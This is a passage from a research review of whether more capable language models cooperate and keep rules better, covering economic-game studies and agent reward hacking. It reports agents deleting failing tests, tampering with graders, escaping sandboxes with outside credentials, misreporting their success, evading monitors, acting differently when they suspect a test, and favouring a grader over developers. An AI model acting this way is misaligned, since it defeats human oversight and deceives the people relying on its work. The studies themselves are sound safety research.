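| GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% | 41% → 32% |

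Every reasoning model was less generous than its counterpart, but the size of the drop varied widely. Contributions to the pool were 98 percentage points lower for Google's reasoning model than for its counterpart, and only 6 points lower when Claude used extended thinking.

Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds without telling them how many there would be. Groups of GPT-4o gained an average of 3,932 points and groups of o1 gained 740. These figures appear to be how much more a whole group earned than it would have if every member had kept all its points, which can be at most 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but GPT-4o contributed less often as the rounds went on, and everyone earned less than in groups without o1.

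Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar contrast in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Each copy began every round by choosing between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and one without these sanctions. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with this design.

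| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |

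The reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, contributed less than the ordinary ones. But o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, the opposite of what would happen if reasoning itself reduced contributions. The high-effort figure comes from only one run, so the trend is at most weak evidence.

Later results weaken the general claim further. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, ten of them about cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8 per cent of decisions without extended thinking and 39.3 per cent with it. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 28.5 and 26.5 per cent. DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated slightly more than its ordinary one. Most of these games had ten rounds, so partners could reciprocate. Perhaps reasoning reduces giving mainly when the recipient can't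 reciprocate, although o1 and o1-mini also gave little in repeated games.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models in six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Size had no significant effect on the first contribution in a public goods game, and larger models settled at slightly lower contributions in later rounds. Training to follow instructions had the largest effect on the first contribution, and models with that training gave more.

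Cooperation doesn't change in a consistent direction across developers and model generations either. Among OpenAI's small models, Affonso found that it fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 to 57 per cent. Rates among OpenAI's models alone range from 1.5 to 54 per cent, so the developer doesn't predict much, although Affonso considers it the best predictor of cooperation. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports cooperation rates from 0 to 100 per cent between models in a prisoner's dilemma, and warns against generalising from any one model.

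### Returning cooperation

Reciprocity has a clearer relationship with capability. Teo told models how much the other players would contribute on average and recorded how much the models contributed in response. At a typical randomness setting, each extra token in that average raised a model's own contribution by 0.18 tokens at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.27 at 7 billion and 0.57 at 32 billion. The usual range for people who match others' contributions is 0.5 to 0.7. The rise looks gradual, but three sizes are too few to rule out a step between them.

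Affonso found much the same within most model generations. The table gives the chance that a model cooperated, given its partner's previous move.

| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 35% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 4% |
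| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 3% |

Larger models reciprocated cooperation more often in the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude groups, but not in the Gemini group. GPT-5 Mini reciprocated far less than the older GPT-4.1 Nano, so a model's generation can matter more than its size. The size comparison is also imperfect because GPT-4.1, Opus and Gemini 3 Pro played only against fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and faced each one once per game, while the smaller models also played one another.

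The final round helps show why a model reciprocates, because its partner can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 per cent of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth. GPT-4.1 fell from 47 to 1.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at about 56 per cent. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma.

The first two models behave like the students who planned to defect once a computer opponent could no longer punish them. The models' earlier cooperation was good moral performance, but it is weak evidence of moral competence. Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, as Affonso suggests, or it may simply not adjust for the end of the game.

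Older models could be harsh to their partners. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) found that larger models generally scored higher across 144 types of two-player game. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, however, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that had defected once. When told in advance that the partner would defect once and then always cooperate, it defected throughout, which earned it the most points at its partner's expense.

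### Unfair offers and punishment

In the ultimatum game, language models vary more than people, who typically offer 40 to 50 per cent. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies* reports average offers from 20 to 60 per cent, depending on the model. When Li and Shirado asked models for the lowest offer they would accept out of 100 points, GPT-4o's answers averaged 10, o1's 7 and DeepSeek-R1's 22. Of the two reasoning models, o1 set a lower minimum than its ordinary counterpart and DeepSeek-R1 set a higher one, so reasoning has no single effect on how readily models reject low offers.

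Third-party punishment is just as uneven. In Li and Shirado's version, one player takes points from another, and the model can give up 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o did so in 98 per cent of trials and o1 in 59 per cent. The rate also fell with reasoning in Google's models, from 100 to 81 per cent, but rose slightly in DeepSeek's and Anthropic's.

GPT-4o punished only 13 per cent of the time when a partner had failed to return its generosity. Chimpanzees retaliate for themselves but have shown little interest in punishing for others, whereas GPT-4o seems to punish more readily for others than for itself. The two games aren't equivalent, though, because taking someone's points is arguably worse than declining to give.

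Given a choice between rewarding and punishing, every model in the game used by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewarded more than it punished, while people punished 1.66 times for every reward. A reward moves one token from giver to receiver, so the group loses nothing. A punishment takes one token from the punisher and three from the target, so the group loses four. Rewards therefore maintain cooperation with less loss to the group when players already cooperate, but they may do little to stop a determined free-rider.

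Teo found that Qwen models of every size contributed less in the final round when punishment was possible, by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens out of 20. People contribute about 12 tokens more when they can punish. Three of the middle-sized models tended to punish those who had contributed most, while the largest punished those who had contributed least. Larger models might be starting to enforce cooperation sensibly, but the pattern was erratic across sizes and changed with the wording. The program that read the models' answers also counted any answer it couldn't interpret as a decision not to punish.

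### Why reasoning models might give less

The drops in generosity may come from better calculation of self-interest. A model that works through the payoffs will find that keeping its points is always better for itself. One copy of o1-mini wrote that giving nothing would "maximize my own payoff". But the same arithmetic shows that the group does best if everyone contributes, so calculation leads to free-riding only in a model that already puts its own score first. The o1 model also didn't calculate consistently, since it contributed more when it started with more points, even though keeping them was still the better choice.

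Alternatively, the models may recognise a textbook game and recall the textbook answer, which is to contribute nothing, and longer reasoning would give them more opportunity to do this. Teo's largest instruction-trained model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, as it should in theory, but it usually didn't contribute less when told that a round was the last. It seems to have recognised the type of game without working out what the rules implied.

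*Benchmarking large language model agent societies* found something similar by changing what a responder gets for refusing an ultimatum offer. Only one of nine models set its minimum acceptable offer at the level the new payoffs implied. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models refused unfair offers more often after the experimenters induced sadness or disgust, as people do. The paper suggests that training data may contain those human findings.

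The third possibility is that rewarding reasoning models for high scores on tasks such as mathematics leads them to treat points in a game as another score to maximise. Li and Shirado similarly suggest that reasoning techniques carry over a competitive approach from programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss.

Score-based training can't be the whole explanation. Li and Shirado also made the ordinary GPT-4o reason in steps, without further training. With 15 steps, it contributed in 33 per cent of trials, down from 96 per cent. In one trial, the steps it generated included ensuring its self-interest. Learning from rewards also doesn't always produce selfishness. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes simple simulated learners that came to divide money fairly when they gave weight to both past experience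 and future rewards.

An experiment could separate the three explanations by taking a reasoning model that keeps its points in the standard game and making one change at a time.

| Change | If it calculates | If it recalls the textbook | If score training is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the same payoffs in an unfamiliar story | Still keeps | Gives more | Still keeps |
| Keep the familiar wording but multiply the pool by 5 | Gives | Still keeps | Gives |
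| Use the same model without score-based training and let it reason for as long | Still keeps | Still keeps | Gives more |

With four players and a multiplier of 5, each unit contributed returns 1.25 units to the giver, so even a selfish player should contribute everything. Only a model that repeats the usual answer would contribute less. The last change requires access to a model's training, which outside researchers rarely have for the leading systems.

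Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues made a change similar to the first one by retelling their game as a story. In the story version, o1-mini behaved largely the same, which is some evidence against recall, unless the model recognised the game in its new form. The explanations can also combine, since a model may recognise the game, check the payoffs and then maximise its score because it was trained to.

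### Prompts, institutions and model strength

Adding a sentence to the prompt can change a model's behavior about as much as switching to a stronger model. GPT-4 began to forgive when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. When Piatti and colleagues reminded agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, groups survived four months longer on average. Without the reminder, survival times for GPT-4 and GPT-4o differed by about five months. The reminder raises the moral question "What if everybody does that?", but it also gives the model the sustainable amount, so it may have helped more with arithmetic than with moral reasoning.

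In Teo's experiment, describing the public goods game as cooperative or competitive had no significant effect on average, though larger models contributed less under the competitive description. The prompts that made a big difference gave the model new information or changed how it reasoned.

Some prompts practically determine the result. The rules in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) state that each model's goal is to maximise its own final payout. A model that free-rides is doing what the experimenter asked, so its choice is weak evidence of how it would behave without that instruction.

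The choice of game can matter even more. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 94 per cent of its tokens in the game with a choice of institutions, more than any other model there. In Affonso's games it cooperated 20 per cent of the time, one of the lowest rates, and it cooperated more often after a partner defected than after a partner cooperated. The two studies differ in payoffs, number of players and wording as well as in the option to punish, so we can't tell from this contrast how much the institution contributed.

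The evidence on institutions alone is less encouraging. Teo compared the same game with and without punishment and found no benefit at any size. In the game that let models choose a group, o1-mini chose the one that couldn't enforce cooperation in 72 per cent of cases, even though one copy cited the lack of enforcement to justify giving nothing. Conversation helped more. Among the models that sometimes kept their lake alive, groups that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22 per cent compared with groups that could. But when the researchers added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit to groups of GPT-4o, the survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

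## Whether more capable AI systems keep rules better

Companies now use language models as agents, which write code, search the web and operate software on a user's behalf. People rely on this work, unlike the choices a model makes in an economic game, but an agent can often pass the check on its work without doing the work. For example, an agent that has to make a program pass a set of tests can delete the test that fails. AI researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating.

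### Cheating rates and strength

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists three kinds of cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and filed no report.

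| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Chance may explain the small differences near the top, but it can't explain the gap between 4 and 63 per cent. An agent that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4 per cent, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

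Capability doesn't explain well how often models cheat. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. In Anthropic's figures from November 2026, Fable 5.2 scores 41.3 per cent and Opus 5.5 about 21 per cent, yet the two cheat equally often. Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheat much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those differences could mean that more capable models are more honest, but they could also come from the newer models' different training.

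In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined whether cheating by AI models is linked to capability. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers cybersecurity tasks in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters while staying within set limits. Another language model read the record of each attempt and flagged any action that was out of scope or against the rules. Every model tried to cheat some of the time, and the rate showed no clear trend with capability. AISI concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal. The flagged cases are a lower bound on cheating, so the results could miss a trend if stronger models cheat in ways that are harder to notice.

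### Safety tests that follow capability

A flat result is informative because many tests of good conduct turn out to measure capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined many models' results on standard benchmarks into a single capability score, then checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. Some correlated closely, including a test of truthful answers and a test of everyday moral judgment. A developer could therefore present a more capable model as a safer one, which is the practice the title refers to. The same effect may partly explain why larger models' answers to Moral Machine dilemmas are steadily closer to human preferences.

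Cheating on AISI's tasks doesn't follow capability in this way, so it tells us something that a capability score does not. But a cheating rate still isn't a direct measure of willingness to cheat. An agent that can do the job honestly has no need of a shortcut, and one that can't find the shortcut has no chance to take it. Suppose that an agent tries the honest way first and succeeds with probability $s$. If it fails, it finds a shortcut with probability $f$ and is willing to use it with probability $w$. It then cheats at the rate

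$$(1-s)\times f\times w$$

The table keeps willingness the same for three imaginary models.

| Model | Honest success ($s$) | Finds the shortcut ($f$) | Willingness ($w$) | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 30% | 50% | 12% |
| Middling | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Strong | 90% | 100% | 50% | 5% |

Cheating rises and then falls, though no model is more principled than another. The strong model would look much worse on harder tasks. Real results also depend heavily on the task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the AI safety institute MIRI, reports that the testing organisation METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at an early version of one set of tasks.

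Cheating also distorts capability scores. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, they passed 41.5 per cent but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating, and the scores of the models that cheated most were up to five times too high. If researchers plot cheating against these scores, models that cheat will look more capable than they are, and the graph may show a link between capability and cheating that doesn't exist.

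### Knowing the rule and keeping it

Some cheating may come from confusion about what the rules allow. When AISI asked models about their attempts, the models often left out the cheating, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. But confusion can't explain all the cheating. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

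These cases support the prediction that rule-keeping depends on more than understanding, since a model can correctly identify a violation and still commit it. A test that asks a model for its verdict can therefore show that it understands a rule without showing that it will follow it.

Instructions can reduce cheating, but not reliably. In Kouremetis's experiment, models cheated in 33.0 per cent of attempts with the ordinary prompt. When a stricter prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5 per cent. However, four models cheated more under one of the anti-cheating prompts than without it. Changing only the prompt could therefore appear to improve conduct more than many new models do.

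### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment in which a model can work without affecting other systems, and counted how often its models used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1 per cent. If rule-breaking simply grew with capability, the older model would have done this less often than the newer one.

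But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its conduct in real use harder to predict. To see how much this suspicion would have to explain, suppose that Mythos 5.2 suspects a test in a fraction $q$ of scenarios and always stays inside the sandbox in those, but leaves it in a fraction $u$ of the rest. The observed rate of leaving is then $(1-q)u$.

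| Scenarios in which suspicion keeps it in line ($q$) | Rate without suspicion ($u$) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 80% | 15.5% |
| 92% | 39% |

Suspicion could account for the whole improvement only if it kept the model from breaking the rules in about 92 per cent of scenarios, assuming that it had no such effect on Mythos 5. Suspicion can be that common. AISI reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. But AISI used a different test, and a model that mentions the possibility may have behaved the same way without it. So the improvement is probably partly real, but we can't tell from these figures how much of it would survive in ordinary use.

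Counting only the suspicions a model voices would not solve this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

Records of real work avoid some of the problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for their own projects. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2 per cent of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in around 2 per cent. Both rates are low. Because people choose which agent to use and for what, such records are a poor way to compare models.

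### Good conduct for the grader's sake

Developers train a model partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the second kind a reward-seeker and found a way to tell them apart.

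Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model follows its developers, the second copy should break the promise more often, and if it seeks reward, the first copy should.

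The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at two stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed wishes changed the earlier version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the later version's by 78. Later versions also sided more with the grader in a set of coding tests on trivial matters, such as which quotation marks to use. Training made little difference when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership.

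The later version kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it believed the grader valued honesty. On that evidence alone, it would look more honest than the earlier version. But it performed well morally with hardly any moral competence, because the promise itself had little influence on what it did.

Putting the beliefs into the training documents was important because some models treated a conflict between users and grader as a test when the researchers described it in the prompt. Those models chose the users because they expected that answer to score well. The method also has a weakness because the documents made honesty more prominent in general, and both copies of the earlier version broke fewer promises after reading them.

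It isn't clear how widely the result applies. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no sign that reinforcement learning had made it a reward-seeker. Olmo may have had too little such training, or the effect may be specific to how o3 was trained.

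### How training selects a motive

Biologists describe natural selection with the Price equation, which in its simplest form is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is a trait, $w$ is the number of offspring, and the bars mark averages. The average of a trait rises if individuals with more of it leave more offspring, whether or not the trait is the cause. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning, with reward in place of offspring. In a simple simulation, reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a useless trait also spread when it tended to accompany good actions and declined when it tended to accompany poor ones. A trait that no action displayed could not spread or decline.

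Steady selection can produce a curve that looks like a threshold. Suppose that a model cheats in 1 per cent of its attempts and that each round of training multiplies the odds of cheating by 1.1. The model cheats in 9 per cent of attempts after 24 rounds, about 50 per cent after 48, and 91 per cent after 72. Someone who tested it only at the start and the end would see a jump from 1 to 91 per cent, even though every round changed the odds by the same factor.

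Developers can use this kind of calculation to forecast a model's conduct. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares predictions with results across 318 training runs. A behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helped predict its frequency afterwards, but predictions were better when they also used the behaviour's advantage under the reward function. Changes to that function accurately predicted how far misbehaviour would fall.

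Cheating and capability can appear together without one causing the other, because varied training can encourage both. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why traits spread in training. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If a model trains on a single task, a trick that works only there is reinforced throughout training. If it trains on a hundred tasks, it practises each such trick about a hundredth as much, but it can practise working out what the grader rewards on all of them. Varied training is also a natural way to make a model more generally capable, so a developer who adds tasks for that purpose may also make the model a reward-seeker,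 unless something in the training counteracts this.

Penalizing a model for every cheat that a monitor detects can teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes confining what a model learns from detected cheats to a separate set of parameters and deleting these after training. In small models, this prevented even cheats that the monitor couldn't detect, and the models still learned the task.

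Rewarding good conduct directly can also work. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) rewarded a 20-billion-parameter model for traits such as truthfulness, following a method OpenAI had reported. The model's conduct improved in areas the training had not covered, and it held up better when prompted to play a bad character. The results with other models were much weaker, possibly because the newer ones had less room to improve. The 20-billion-parameter model stayed the same size throughout, so an increase in size can't explain its better conduct.

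### Following the group

AI agents increasingly work in teams, where one agent's cheating can spread to the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted. The difference persisted on a new problem with an empty record, where 70 per cent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent if they had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

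Enforcement had a limited effect. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most also copied one labelled as rejected. The agents may have learned from the record mainly that a shortcut existed. Young vervet monkeys also adopt their group's practices, but these agents adopted one that the record marked as a failure. The models' capability did not change during any of this, so comparing a strong model with a weak one is of little use if only one of them has seen its teammates cheat.

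### What a clean test would hold fixed

On present evidence, AI systems do not consistently keep rules better or worse as they become more capable. Their training, their instructions and the others they interact with all strongly affect how well they keep rules. Better evidence could still reveal a modest effect of capability, because the released models compared so far also differ in other ways.

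A clean test would train models of several sizes on the same text, then give each size two versions of the same later training, one that sometimes rewards cheating and one that never does. The tasks would need adjusting so that every model solves about half of them honestly, since otherwise the weaker models would have more reason to cheat. Every model would also need to be able to find the shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) would help because it builds detectable cheats into coding tasks, so a program can count how often models cheat without relying on another model to judge. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) links tasks into chains of different lengths, which would show whether models that behave well on short chains still do so on long ones.

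The researchers would use the same prompts for every model and hide other agents' work. They would also ask each model separately whether the shortcut is allowed, so that they could compare models that understand the rule equally well. How much each model suspects a test is the hardest thing to equalise, because larger models may be better at recognising one. Researchers could mix the tasks with real work, or change what the models believe about the grader as Højmark and colleagues did.

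If size itself affects cheating, small and large models with the same training should differ in how much they cheat. If the effect of size depends only on what training rewards, they should cheat about equally when training never rewards cheating, but the larger models should learn to cheat faster when it does.

Even if the rate of cheating stayed the same as models became more capable, the danger could grow. A model that cheats in 1 per cent of a million tasks cheats 10,000 times, and the harm depends on what the model can do each time. AISI warns that a stronger model's cheats may be harder to detect and do more damage. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark left their sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.
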